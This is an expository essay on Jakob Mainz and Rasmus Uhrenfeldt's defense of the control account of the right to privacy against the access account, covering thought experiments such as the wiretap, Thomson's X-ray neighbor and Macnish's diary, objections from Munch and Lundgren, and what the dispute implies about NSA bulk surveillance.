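# Jakob Mainz's defense of the control account of the right to privacy

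## The dispute between control and access before 2020

Jakob Thrane Mainz and Rasmus Uhrenfeldt defended the control account of the right to privacy while both were philosophers at Aalborg University in Denmark. In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) argued that someone can violate your right to privacy by taking away your control over personal information, even if nobody ever looks at it. They took this as a reason to prefer the control account to its main rival, the access account, on which a violation requires that someone actually accesses the information. They soon had to revise their position. In *Privacy Rights, and Why Negative Control is Not a Dead End*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2021) conceded that Lauritz Munch and Björn Lundgren had found counterexamples to their definition of control. Mainz had meanwhile defended an access account of privacy itself, as distinct from the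 right to privacy, and Mainz (2021) lists a prize from the journal *Res Publica* for that work.

### Privacy and the right to privacy

Privacy is a condition, and a person can have more or less of it. The right to privacy is a claim on other people not to interfere with that condition. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt illustrate the difference with the example of a woman who invites strangers to watch her at home. She has less privacy, but none of the strangers has violated her right, because she invited them. The philosopher William Parent made the same distinction in *A New Definition of Privacy for the Law* (1983), pointing out that investigators sometimes gather personal facts responsibly, as a necessary part of police work. The suspect then loses some privacy without suffering the kind of wrong that the right protects against.

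The right at issue is a moral one that doesn't depend on a country's law. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt assume that its holder can waive it, as the woman at home did, and that other considerations can outweigh it, so a surveillance program might infringe the right and still be justified. Using "account" for a view about the right and "theory" for a view about the concept helps keep the two apart, though the literature doesn't always follow this usage. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt call it "frustratingly difficult" to tell which authors are describing a condition and which a right.

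Both accounts state necessary and sufficient conditions for a violation of the right to privacy. On the control account, a person's right is violated if and only if she has involuntarily lost control over unwanted access to personal information about her. The access account also requires that somebody actually access the information.

Every violation on the access account is therefore also a violation on the control account. The accounts disagree only when a person has lost control of information that nobody has accessed. The word "actually" matters because if another person's mere ability to read your letters counted as access, access would amount to little more than your lack of control, and the two accounts would merge.

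Mainz and Uhrenfeldt claim to offer only a pro tanto reason for the control account, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh.

### Moore and the case for control

Rickless (2007), in *The Right to Privacy Unveiled*, judged that control views were perhaps the majority among philosophers who think of the right to privacy as a right of its own. Part of their appeal comes from the role of control in friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* article, Charles Fried argued in 1968 that people shape their friendships by sharing more with some than with others, which they can do only if they decide who learns what.

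Mainz and Uhrenfeldt take Adam Moore as their model control theorist. In *Toward Informational Privacy Rights* (2007), Moore defined privacy as control over access to oneself and to information about oneself, and held that such control gives people room to develop as they see fit. The right he describes covers bodies and places as well as information, but the dispute with the access account has mostly concerned information, such as a person's health, income or sexual orientation.

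Two of Moore's cases concern a safe. In the first, someone uses an X-ray device to see what your safe holds, which could be a stolen photo, a borrowed photo or nothing at all. In the second, the onlooker has no short-term memory and immediately forgets anything they learn. Moore thinks the onlooker violates your right to privacy in both cases, because they have crossed a boundary without justification, whether or not they retain any information. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt read the second case as Moore's argument that loss of control is sufficient for a violation.

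The case is a weaker test between the two accounts than it looks. The onlooker does see into the safe, if only for a moment, so a defender of the access account can agree that a violation occurred and attribute it to that look. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt notice this difficulty and answer that the brief access does not drive Moore's intuition. They may be right about Moore, but a defender of the access account would still have no reason to concede. A better test would use a case in which nobody learns anything, even briefly.

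In Moore's other case, borrowed from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, Fred and Ginger shout at each other with the windows open, and people in the street hear them. The passers-by have accessed personal information, yet Moore sees no violation. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt take this as support for the claim that loss of control is necessary for a violation, because the couple could close the windows at any time and so still have control. Moore himself says that the couple waived their right by behaving as they did. A person can waive a right over something while losing control of it, so on his account the verdict does not depend on the couple's ability to shut the windows.

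### Thomson's neighbor and Macnish's diary

The best-known case against the control account also involves X-rays. In *The Right to Privacy*, Thomson (1975) imagines a neighbor who invents a device for looking through walls, in a passage that Mainz and Uhrenfeldt quote. Once the device exists, you lose control over who can look at you, because you can no longer prevent it by going home and closing the doors. But the neighbor does not violate your right to privacy until he points the device at your wall. If Thomson is right, loss of control is not sufficient for a violation.

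Thomson's defense of access was part of a larger argument that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, such as property rights and rights over one's own person, and that every violation of it is better understood as a violation of one of those. Thomas Scanlon replied in the same year that some of the rights in the cluster, such as a general right not to be looked at, do not exist, and that privacy is based on special interests in being free from certain intrusions. One can accept the verdict on the neighbor and still reject the view that privacy is a cluster of other rights.

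Mainz and Uhrenfeldt treat a thought experiment by Kevin Macnish as the standard modern statement of the access view. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2016; journal issue 2018), Macnish imagines leaving a diary on a table in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it at a stranger's table. The stranger explains that she saw the owner leave without it, picked it up for safekeeping, and kept it shut because she knows how intimate her own diary is. The owner had no control over the diary for thirty minutes, but Macnish concludes that the owner lost no privacy and would have lost some only if someone had opened the diary and read it.

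Macnish considers the objection that the diary was found innocently, whereas governments do not stumble on people's emails. Macnish answers with a second case, in which a spy aims a laser microphone at the closed windows of a house to pick up a married couple's conversation. If the couple suspect this and play music at the window, the spy hears nothing useful. Macnish counts the deliberate attempt as a wrong but denies that the spy has violated the couple's informational privacy. This verdict is harder to accept than the one about the diary, because the spy is trying to listen.

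Julie Inness, whom Macnish regards as the most thorough defender of control, had made this point in 1992. Inness describes a woman who hides under the bed from a peeping Tom at the window, and another who drags a friend into a closet because a third person is trying to overhear them. The access view counts these as only threatened violations. Inness disagrees, because the woman in the closet would complain that someone is invading her privacy, not threatening it. Macnish replies that everyday speech is a poor guide, since "invading" is quicker to say and more forceful. The peeping Tom does invade a private space by looking into the bedroom, but as far as information goes, the two women have faced a threat and escaped it. Neither side offers much beyond a judgment about the cases.

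The labels "control" and "access" are rough. Hyman Gross and Ernest van den Haag, for example, appear both on Macnish's list of access theorists and among the writers Moore cites for a control-based definition. Writers also used the word "control" loosely, and Mainz and Uhrenfeldt later answered both Thomson and Macnish by distinguishing three kinds of control.

### Two objections and Lundgren's dilemma

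Philosophers call examples like Thomson's neighbor and Macnish's diary threatened loss cases. In these cases, someone could access information about another person but does not. Control theories of the concept of privacy seem to imply that the other person has lost privacy. Critics find this implausible because that person is so far only in danger of losing it.

Moore replies that such cases do not count against a right to control access, and that critics conflate the condition of privacy with the right to privacy. The reply has some merit in the diary case, since the owner lost control through forgetfulness and it would be strange to accuse the helpful stranger of violating anything. But it does not answer Thomson's case, which Thomson states in terms of the right from the start.

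The other standard objection comes from Parent, and Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, calls it the voluntary divulgence objection. Suppose a man freely tells a friend everything about himself. He exercises control by deciding what to reveal, so if privacy is control, he seems to have as much privacy as before. Parent thinks he obviously has less. This fits Parent's definition of privacy as the condition of others not knowing undocumented personal information about oneself, where "undocumented" means absent from the public record. On that definition, the man loses privacy as his friend learns more such information about him.

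Inness would disagree, because she thinks people who confide in a friend include the friend in their private realm and lose no privacy. Macnish thinks they do lose privacy but gain intimacy, which is usually more valuable. Whoever is right, the objection applies only to the concept of privacy. Nobody has violated the talkative man's right to privacy, and defenders of the control account need not claim otherwise.

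In 2020 Björn Lundgren combined the two objections into a dilemma for control theories, arguing that the reply to each is inconsistent with the reply to the other. To answer the case of the man who tells his friend everything, a control theorist can say that privacy comes in degrees and that a person has it to the degree that she controls access to her private matters. The man then has less privacy because he has less control than before. But this reply does not answer the diary objection, because the diary's owner also had less control for half an hour.

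The theorist can deal with the diary case by saying instead that a person has privacy to the degree that others respect that she should have control. On this view, the diary's owner lost no privacy, because the stranger respected this perfectly. But if respect is what counts, the first problem returns, because the man can tell his secrets to any number of people and keep all his privacy, provided they are respectful listeners. Lundgren gives the example of a couple who accidentally leave a webcam streaming while they reveal intimate facts about their relationship. However considerate the viewers are, it is hard to believe that the couple loses no privacy, especially if there are many viewers.

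Lundgren considers whether the control account could escape both problems by defining privacy as control over how one can present oneself to others, an idea somewhat like Andrei Marmor's. This proposal gives the right answer in both cases, since the man who has told his friend everything can no longer present himself to that friend as he likes, while the diary's owner still can, because the stranger has read nothing. But Lundgren argues that it does so only because this sort of control changes when someone learns something. On that reading, the proposal is an access theory under another name. Menges calls this line of attack the collapse objection. In the same year, Menges answered the dilemma with a notion of "source control", which depends on whether the person is the right kind of source of the information's flow to others.

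Lundgren used the dilemma against control accounts of the concept of privacy and allowed that a reasonable control account of the right to privacy can handle both cases. Extending the argument to the right requires the further claim that, because privacy is what the right to privacy is a right to, the right cannot be defined by control if privacy is not control. Anyone who combines a control account of the right with an access theory of the concept has to reject that claim.

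### What hangs on the choice after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting internet and telephone data on a vast scale. Macnish noticed that the two sides in the debate that followed seemed to be arguing about different things. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the US senator Rand Paul described the programs as breaches or invasions of privacy. The NSA's director said that two of the programs protected Americans' privacy, and a journalist who interviewed the agency's officials had the impression that they didn't see collection in itself as a threat to privacy.

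Macnish's explanation is that the critics assumed a control view of privacy and the agencies assumed an access view. On the control view, the agencies invaded the privacy of everyone whose data they took. On the access view, they invaded the privacy of only the far smaller group whose records an analyst opened.

Macnish agrees with the agencies that collecting data without reading it does not violate privacy, but argues that it can do as much harm as a violation, or more. Macnish returns to the coffee shop example and makes the diary's owner a public figure with something to hide. In one version, the stranger secretly reads the diary and does nothing further. In another, she never opens it, guesses from the owner's face that it contains a scandal, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. Only the first stranger invades the owner's privacy, but the second leaves the owner worse off. Because Macnish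 stipulates that the secret reading has no further consequences, the comparison shows that unread information can do the greater harm, not that it usually does.

You also face a risk when someone else holds your information. They decide what happens to it and stand to gain, as you did when you held it, but any harm still falls on you. Macnish, drawing on work by Jonathan Wolff, thinks this encourages the new holder to take risks that could harm you. When the holder is a secretive state, people may avoid lawful demonstrations or stop criticizing policy, because they cannot tell whether anyone has read their messages and find it prudent to assume that someone has.

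Macnish sees a practical advantage in putting the complaint this way. An agency accused of violating everyone's privacy can answer that it opens only a few, targeted records. A complaint about insecurity and risk is harder to answer, because the critics who make it already accept the agency's definition of privacy.

Macnish assumes that access means access by a human being, but whether a search by a machine also counts is an open question. According to the Snowden disclosures, automated systems searched the collected data for key words and phrases. Macnish concedes that if such searches count as access, the agencies violated privacy on a huge scale even on the access view, since the machines presumably searched everything. The control and access accounts would then lead to much the same conclusion about the NSA, and the choice between them would matter mainly for stored data that no person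 or program examines.

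## The 2020 argument: a wiretap that hears nothing

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accept Macnish's point that the choice between control and access affects what we should say about bulk data collection. They improve both accounts, test them on an invented case about a tapped telephone, and turn to surveillance by the NSA only at the end. The telephone case supports the control account, which in turn supports the verdict that much surveillance violates the right to privacy even when nobody looks at the data. Someone who doubts the judgment about the telephone gets no reason from this argument to accept the verdict on the NSA.

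In his doctoral thesis, *I Know What You Will Do Next Summer*, Mainz (2021) dates the central idea to a three-week research stay in Amsterdam in early 2019. The two were visiting the privacy scholar Beate Rössler, and they borrowed a set of distinctions from philosophical work on liberty.

### The starting definitions

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt number their definitions as they revise them. CA1, the basic control account, has involuntary loss of control as its only condition. AA1 adds a second condition, actual access. Access here means that a person forms an epistemic relation to the information, for example by coming to know it.

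They take no side on what rights are in general. Their argument is meant to work whether a right serves its holder's interests, as some philosophers think, or gives her control over what other people owe her, as others think.

An access theorist could have started from the simpler schema in Lundgren (2021), *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions*, on which someone violates your right to privacy if and only if they access your private matters. The schema leaves aside complications such as consent and has no clause about control. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt have a reason to include one, since otherwise a friend you confide in would violate your right by listening. But an access theorist who accepts AA1 can win the argument only with threatened loss cases that the control account wrongly counts as violations.

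### Three kinds of control

Whether there are such cases depends on what "control" means. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguish three kinds. You have Positive Control over a piece of information if you try, or could try, to give another person actual access to it, and succeed, as when you can show a neighbor a private letter. You have Negative Control if you can stop a person who attempts to access it, as when you can stop the neighbor who reaches for the letter. You have Republican Control if the other person can't access it at all, as when the neighbor couldn't read the letter even if he tried.

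The models come from political philosophy, and *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy* (Mainz 2021) explains the parallels, which are loose. Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, the ability to do things. Someone who stops you from running reduces your negative freedom, while a disability that leaves you unable to run reduces your positive freedom. Philip Pettit argued that a person could have both and still be unfree. A slave with a benevolent owner may meet no interference, but the owner could interfere at any time. Pettit's republican freedom requires that nobody have that power.

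Mainz and Uhrenfeldt mention an important difference between Berlin's negative liberty and their Negative Control. Negative liberty has a counterfactual definition, so it depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances, whereas Negative Control concerns a person who is in fact attempting to get the information. The replies to Thomson and Macnish rely on this requirement of an actual attempt.

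### Repairing both accounts

Smith likes to tell his co-worker Jones about his sex life. One day Jones puts his fingers in his ears, and Smith finishes the story anyway. Smith has tried to give Jones access and failed, so he has lost Positive Control. If that were the relevant kind of control, Jones would have violated Smith's right to privacy by refusing to listen, which is absurd. (Joel Feinberg thought that in a case like this the talker violates the listener's privacy. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reply that this confuses privacy with liberty or autonomy.)

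A variant of the case raises the same problem for the access account. Peter has been standing in the room unnoticed, and after Smith leaves, Peter tells Jones the story. Jones now has access to it, and Smith had no Positive Control over that access. Yet if anyone has violated Smith's right, it is Peter, who eavesdropped. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt therefore replace "control" with "Negative Control" in both definitions, which gives CA2 and AA2.

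A person can lose some of this control and keep the rest. In the imaginary country of Futuria, the law forces everyone who turns twenty to give one of fifty companies access to very personal information. Sarah, a resident, can refuse any particular company, including the forty-eight she dislikes, but she can't refuse them all. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think this violates her right to privacy. They accept that democratic states therefore constantly infringe the right when they obtain people's financial and medical records, but add that weightier considerations can justify it.

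The next repair removes the word "unwanted". The word seems redundant if it expresses the importance of being able to exclude others, because "control" already covers that. If it describes the person's wishes, it faces counterexamples. Suppose A has hurt C's feelings and nervously rehearses an apology with a friend. C eavesdrops out of vengeance, hoping to learn something to spread around, and then tells A that she heard it all. C has violated A's right, even though A is relieved not to have to apologize face to face and, if asked beforehand, would have wanted C to listen.

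Rössler objected that A wants to deliver the apology, not to suffer the intrusion. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt answer by changing the case so that A does want C to intrude, because A would then feel even with C. This seems right, because secretly welcoming an intrusion is different from permitting it, and only permission waives a right. Dropping "unwanted" gives CA3 and AA3.

The last repair concerns who causes the loss of control. Suppose the wind blows your diary out of your half-open bag and it lands open on the sidewalk. A pedestrian picks it up for you and can't avoid reading a few lines. In a similar case, which Moore took from Rickless, a gust of wind knocks down a couple's front door and carries the sound of their quiet quarrel across the street to Stuart, who is washing his car. In both cases someone loses control and someone else gets access, but nobody has violated anyone's right to privacy.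 Mainz and Uhrenfeldt conclude that a loss of control violates the right only if it results from something another agent does and is responsible for.

They also use the storm to reinterpret Macnish's diary. In their view, the helpful stranger in the coffee shop commits no violation because the owner lost control through forgetfulness, not because the diary stayed shut. This doesn't follow from the storm case, which shows only that access is not enough for a violation, and that is consistent with AA1. The owner's carelessness also can't explain why the stranger commits no violation, because if she had opened the diary and read it, she would have violated the owner's right even though the owner was just as careless. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt give a better explanation of the diary later in the paper.

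With all three repairs in place, the definitions are these:

- CA4: Someone violates A's right to privacy if and only if A has involuntarily lost Negative Control over access to personal information about A, and this loss is due to actions for which another agent, B, is responsible.
- AA4: Someone violates A's right to privacy if and only if (1) A has involuntarily lost Negative Control over access to personal information about A, due to actions for which another agent, B, is responsible, and (2) B or someone else actually accesses the information.

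### The test case

In the case called Wiretapping, Smith secretly taps his neighbor Jones's telephone with a device that lets him listen to Jones's conversations without violating Jones's property rights. Jones is on vacation for several months, so there are no conversations to hear. The stipulation about property matters because a follower of Thomson might otherwise say that Smith wrongs Jones by interfering with something Jones owns.

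Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think that Smith clearly violates Jones's right to privacy. CA4 implies this, because Smith attempts to get at Jones's personal information, Jones cannot prevent him, and Smith is responsible for the situation. AA4 does not, because Smith never obtains the information.

An access theorist could reply that Smith at least learns that Jones isn't using the telephone. Munch (2021), in *Why ‘Negative Control’ is a Dead End*, suspects that this is enough for actual access. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt grant that Smith has this information but doubt that it explains our reaction. In support, they imagine that the tap malfunctions without Smith noticing, so he doesn't even learn that the line is silent. They think he would still violate Jones's right.

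The malfunction makes things harder for the access account, but it also creates some difficulty for CA4. In the original case, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt say that Jones has lost control because Smith can now listen to his calls. With a broken tap Smith can't, so they have to say that Jones lacks control because luck, and nothing in Jones's power, kept Smith out. Their remark that Negative Control can disappear even where "contingent circumstances" prevent access suggests that they would say this. But then the loss depends less on what Smith can do than on what he tries to do.

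In their 2021 reply to critics, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt explain that they chose the case of Smith and Jones as a paradigm of a privacy violation. They are looking for a reflective equilibrium, a fit between general theories and considered judgments about cases, and they hold that a theory has to give way when it conflicts with a strong enough judgment. This method is common in moral philosophy, but here it requires a strong judgment that Smith violates Jones's right to privacy. Many readers may be sure only that Smith wrongs Jones, which could be true even if he tried to violate Jones's right and failed.

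If having privacy means that others don't access your information, Jones has as much privacy after the wiretap as before. The verdict then implies that Smith could violate Jones's right to privacy without reducing Jones's privacy. Mainz notes in the thesis that the 2020 paper rejected the view that every violation involves a loss of privacy. The authors came to accept that view in 2021 and withdrew their verdict on Wiretapping.

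Mainz and Uhrenfeldt expected the complaint that their example is unfair, since a case without access will inevitably count against an account that requires access. They answer that no example from the access theorists supports access as decisively as Wiretapping supports control, and they invite their opponents to produce one. Testing a necessary condition on a case that doesn't meet it is fair, because that is how counterexamples work. But the invitation leaves their opponents little room. Given how Mainz and Uhrenfeldt formulated the access account, only a threatened loss case could meet it, and they believe they can explain those cases.

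### The X-ray device and the diary

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt argue that CA4 does not imply that Thomson's neighbor violates your right to privacy before he points his X-ray device at your wall. It may seem to, since his invention took away your control, but they reply that you lost only Republican Control. He is now able to look, but you keep Negative Control until he attempts to. He makes that attempt when he trains the device on your wall, and CA4 then implies, as Thomson holds, that he violates your right.

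The same reasoning applies to Macnish's diary. For half an hour the stranger could have read it but never tried, so the owner lost only Republican Control. This explanation is better than the one based on the owner's forgetfulness because it also explains why opening the diary would have been a violation. It also makes the responsibility clause seem less necessary. Neither the pedestrian in the storm nor Stuart with his car was trying to learn anything, so on this reading nobody lost Negative Control in those cases either.

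The reply to Thomson works, and her own wording supports it. She places the violation at the moment when the neighbor trains the device on the house, which fits an attempt at least as well as it fits access. But other control theorists may not welcome the narrower notion of control. Inness thought that a peeping Tom invades a woman's privacy even if she hides under the bed in time. Because the woman can prevent him from seeing her by hiding, she keeps her Negative Control. CA4 therefore implies, as Macnish holds, that the peeping Tom has not violated her right to privacy with respect to information about her.

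### From the wiretap to the NSA

Mainz and Uhrenfeldt then return to the NSA. They argue that on CA4, the agency violates people's right to privacy by undermining their ability to prevent it, or anyone else, from accessing their information. Once the information is in the agency's database, people no longer control access to it, even if no employee ever looks. On AA4, there is no violation until an employee looks. If access requires a person to form an epistemic relation to the information, automated searches would not be violations either. Macnish likewise argues in *Mass Surveillance* that automated mass surveillance involves no significant loss of privacy.

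The verdict on CA4 is hard to reconcile with the reply to Thomson. Someone whose emails lie unread in a government database seems to be in the same position as someone whose neighbor owns an X-ray device. The agency could look but hasn't. If nothing else has happened, she has lost Republican Control but not Negative Control, and CA4 implies that nobody has violated her right. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt can reach their conclusion about the NSA only if collecting or storing data counts as an attempt to access it, and they don't argue that it does.

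There is a case for counting the agency's collection as an attempt. The agency did more than acquire an ability. It took the data, and according to Macnish it apparently did so to let analysts search them. Smith's case is similar, since we know that he tapped the line but not that he ever listened. If installing a tap is already an attempt to hear Jones's calls, then copying a person's messages may be an attempt to read them.

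On the other hand, Smith presumably wants to hear Jones in particular, while the agency has no interest in most of the people whose data it stores. Taking possession of something isn't enough for an attempt, because the stranger in the coffee shop did that with the diary. Preparing to look isn't enough either, since Thomson's neighbor presumably built his device to use it. The closest parallel to the NSA would be a stranger who takes the diary home unopened in case it becomes useful. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt don't discuss such a case, and it isn't clear what their definition implies about it.

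If the attempt begins only when someone searches the database, the two accounts differ much less. CA4 would then count unsuccessful searches as violations where AA4 would not, but it would not count storage alone as a violation. The difference could still be large in practice, because a keyword search that runs through every record might count as an attempt on every person in the database, including the many whose records no analyst reads.

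Others have raised the underlying question about the definition rather than about stored data. Munch points out that only the attempt clause separates Negative Control from Republican Control, and wonders whether the difference is meaningful. Mainz concedes in a footnote that a full account of Negative Control would have to explain what an attempt is, but leaves this for another occasion. Someone who tries to learn the contents of a neighbor's health records by reading the neighbor's mind, for example, may not be making a genuine attempt.

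It may be possible to object to unread databases even if nobody has tried to read them. Lundgren imagines a hacker who breaks the security of a cloud service so that anyone can read your very personal files, although nobody does. Lundgren thinks it reasonable to hold that the hacker has violated your right to privacy, and suggests that the reason is the risk of access, not the loss of control. For the NSA, the question would then be how likely it is that someone will read your messages, rather than whether the agency has tried to. Lundgren suggests that an access theorist could adopt this idea, but doesn't settle whether they should.

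Even apart from the problem about attempts, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt claim only a pro tanto reason to favor the control account, and so only a pro tanto reason to say that surveillance without access violates the right to privacy. They allow that other problems could show that the access account is better overall. Mainz names one possibility in the thesis. Some philosophers ground the right to privacy in the danger that others will use information about you to harm you. If you have the right only when that harm is very likely, the 2020 definition is probably too wide, because it gives you a right over information that nobody is likely to use against you.

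## Objections from Munch and Lundgren, and the authors' reply, 2021

Two replies to the 2020 paper appeared in the journal *Res Publica* in March 2021. Lundgren (2021), in *Confusion and the Role of Intuitions in the Debate on the Conception*, tried to correct long-standing mistakes in the literature and sketched how an access theorist could explain the intuitions that seem to favor control. Munch criticized the definition of Negative Control. The two independently arrived at nearly the same counterexample. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt replied to both that July.

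### The button Jones doesn't press

Munch grants that Negative Control seems to get around Thomson's X-ray case, but objects with a variation on the authors' own example, called Wiretapping #2. Smith taps Jones's telephone as before, but Jones now owns an even better device that, unknown to Smith, shows him when someone is tapping his line and lets him end the tap by pressing a button. Jones doesn't press it. Because he can stop Smith, he has Negative Control on the 2020 definition, so CA4, the authors' final version of the control account, implies that nobody has violated his right to privacy. Munch thinks that Smith plainly has. If so, a loss of Negative Control isn't necessary for a violation.

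Munch compares Jones to an assault victim who could easily have fought off the attacker. Fighting back might have been prudent, but the attacker violates the victim's rights either way. Thomson had made a similar point in 1975, arguing that a man's failure to shield his picture from an X-ray device, when he could have, doesn't make it all right for others to look. Munch adds that Jones's inaction doesn't show he wanted Smith to listen, since he could have had other reasons for doing nothing, and stipulates that Jones hasn't consented, even tacitly.

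Mainz and Uhrenfeldt concede the point, objecting only that the example doesn't explain why Jones doesn't press the button. He might have to give up a lot to press it, he might freeze, or he might like having Smith listen. They think Smith violates Jones's right in every case, though the wrong is much less serious if Jones enjoys being listened to.

In Lundgren's version, which Mainz and Uhrenfeldt quote, Jones has a machine that prevents wiretapping, so Smith hears nothing. They call this case "almost identical" to Munch's, but in Munch's case Smith hears whatever is said on the line, which is an important difference in a dispute about access. They first grant that Smith violates Jones's right in both cases, but then say in a footnote that he plausibly didn't violate it if Jones switched Lundgren's machine on.

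Munch adds that access accounts can easily explain Wiretapping #2, because Smith gets access. In 2020 Mainz and Uhrenfeldt had invited access theorists to produce an example that favored access as strongly as Wiretapping favored control, and they now admit this may be one. But it doesn't help AA4, their formulation of the access account, which also requires a loss of Negative Control and so too implies that Smith commits no violation. An access theorist needs something closer to Lundgren's simple schema, on which access to someone's private matters is enough for a violation.

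### Negative Control #2

In a footnote, Munch raises another problem with the 2020 definition, which says that you have Negative Control if you can stop a person who is attempting to get your information. When nobody is attempting to, you don't have it. People who leave your information alone would therefore deprive you of Negative Control, and if lacking it is part of what makes a violation objectionable, it is hard to see why leaving you alone isn't objectionable too. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt admit that this is strange. It also casts doubt on their reply to Thomson that you keep Negative Control until the neighbor aims his X-ray device at your wall, because the definition, read literally, doesn't give you Negative Control before then.

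To deal with both problems they borrow a definition that Mainz had written for the concept of privacy, and offer it as a starting point for a better account of the right. A has Negative Control #2 over a piece of information with respect to B if and only if either (i) or (ii) is true, and (iii) is true as well:

- (i) B makes no attempt to access the information or to give others access to it.
- (ii) B does make such an attempt but fails, because of A's intentional efforts to prevent it, because of random circumstances, or because of B's own incompetence.
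- (iii) A does not voluntarily let B have the information.

Condition (i) answers Munch's footnote. A person now has control by default and can lose it only if somebody makes an attempt. Condition (ii) answers Wiretapping #2. When Jones does not press the button, Smith's attempt succeeds, so Jones lacks Negative Control and Smith violates his right. If Jones had pressed it, his action would have made the attempt fail, and he would have kept control.

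Mainz gives examples to explain the clauses about chance and incompetence in condition (ii). In one, lightning kills B just before B gets to A's information. In another, B jumps up and down on the sidewalk, hoping to see into A's apartment on the fifth floor. Without these clauses, A would lose privacy in both cases, even though B learns nothing.

Condition (iii) suits the concept of privacy, because a person who tells a friend her secrets has less privacy afterward. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt drop it for the right to privacy because, they say, Smith would otherwise violate Jones's right merely because Jones chose to tell him a secret. They may not have needed to drop it, since CA4 counts only involuntary losses of control. Dropping it also doesn't solve the problem on its own. If Smith asks Jones a personal question and Jones answers, Smith has attempted to get the information and succeeded, so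 neither (i) nor (ii) is true. Only the word "involuntarily" in CA4 prevents this from being a violation, and it has to mean something like "without consent", because in Wiretapping #2 Jones also lets Smith have information he could have withheld.

In the 2020 version, control was an ability, and Jones had it if he could stop Smith. In the revised version, control depends on whether anyone tries to get the information and what happens if they do. Someone who couldn't stop anybody therefore has Negative Control #2 as long as nobody tries. Jones lacks it, even though he could stop Smith at any moment.

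Mainz and Uhrenfeldt acknowledge that it sounds odd to say that Jones has no control. They compare him to the owner of a painting who decides not to fend off a burglar. The burglar still violates the owner's right to control the painting, even if the owner could easily have stopped him. That seems correct, but it is much the same point as Munch's about assault, that people keep their rights when they choose not to defend them. It doesn't follow that a man who can end a wiretap by pressing a button has no control over it.

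### The stolen car

Lundgren also objects that a control account of the right to privacy commits its defenders to a control theory of the concept of privacy. The objection relies on a premise from *A Dilemma for Privacy as Control* (Lundgren 2020), that privacy is the object of the right. If Lundgren is correct, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt can't dismiss the counterexamples to control theories of privacy as irrelevant to their account.

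Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accept the premise and agree that control doesn't define privacy, but they deny that anything about the right to privacy follows from this. In their view, people have a control right to a condition that consists in something other than control, such as other people's lack of access. This differs from claiming that people have a right to a condition that consists in control.

Their analogy is a stolen car, which the thief possesses even though only the owner has a right over it. We can define property rights partly in terms of control without defining possession that way, even though owning a car includes having a right to possess it.

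The analogy does show that a right and its object can have different definitions. But the owner keeps the control right while the thief drives away, so it differs from Negative Control, which people are supposed to lose when someone violates their right to privacy. The control right is closer to what Munch calls normative control, the moral power to decide whether another person's conduct wrongs you. Jones has this power over the tapping of his telephone because he could give Smith permission, and he keeps it whatever Smith does or is able to do.

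Munch suggests violations of privacy rights may well involve normative control, but doesn't think this can rescue the control account, because control theorists are looking for a kind of control over facts in the world that is specifically at stake in privacy violations. Normative control is a moral relation between people, and it comes with any right that its holder can waive, so an access theorist can accept it too. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt don't take up this argument. They say people have control rights over access to their information, "whatever that means exactly".

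### The prison hatch and the old curtains

Lundgren's remaining objection is that Wiretapping will persuade only those who already have control-based intuitions. Access theorists can deny that Smith violates Jones's right. Or they can agree that he does but explain the violation without mentioning control, by holding that the right protects people from substantial risks of access as well as from access itself. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt call this the substantial risk view.

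Lundgren developed the idea in an article published in November 2021. Suppose Jane does something that she knows is more than 99 percent likely to expose a very private matter of Joe's. If exposing it would violate Joe's right to privacy, Lundgren thinks we should say that Jane violates the right even if, by luck, nothing comes out. The case of the hacker who opens up cloud storage that nobody then reads is similar. Lundgren argues that saying the hacker violates some right other than privacy makes it hard to explain why it matters whether the exposed files are private.

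Lundgren compares risk with control by imagining a prisoner in a cell with a hatch that someone else controls and never opens. On a simple control account, that person's control already infringes the prisoner's right to privacy, while on a simple access account there is no infringement yet. An access theorist who includes risk can agree with the control theorist that the right is infringed, but on the grounds that someone might look through the hatch.

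Lundgren then supposes that the hatch is a dummy that can't open, so there is no risk, although the prisoner doesn't know this. An access theorist who still wants to count this case as a violation could add that nobody may make you believe that your private matters are at risk, or leave you seriously unsure whether they are. Lundgren shows how to write these conditions into the definition but thinks doing so would confuse the right to privacy with a right to know that one's privacy is safe.

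Private matters are always at some risk, so the risk view needs a threshold. Lundgren suggests counting only a substantial increase in risk, or allowing other considerations to override the right when the increase is smaller. Wiretapping does not obviously pass such a threshold. Jones is away for months, and if Smith removes the tap before Jones returns, Smith was never likely to hear anything. To find a violation, a risk theorist has to assume that the tap stays on or that Jones might come home early.

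Mainz and Uhrenfeldt reply that the risk view differs greatly from the original access theories, including Thomson's, and that Wiretapping still counts against those theories. They also think the risk view gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose you see your neighbor about to peep into your bedroom, and you close the curtains in time. The curtains are old and could easily have fallen down, but they hold. On the risk view, the neighbor has violated your right to privacy. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt find it more natural to say that he tried and failed to violate it, and they compare the risk view to classifying attempted murder as murder.

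Lundgren can resist this comparison. On the risk view, the right forbids both access and risking access, but the two needn't be the same, much as people might have rights against being endangered as well as against being killed. Still, given the curtains example, it is fair to ask whether protection against access and protection against risk belong to one right or two.

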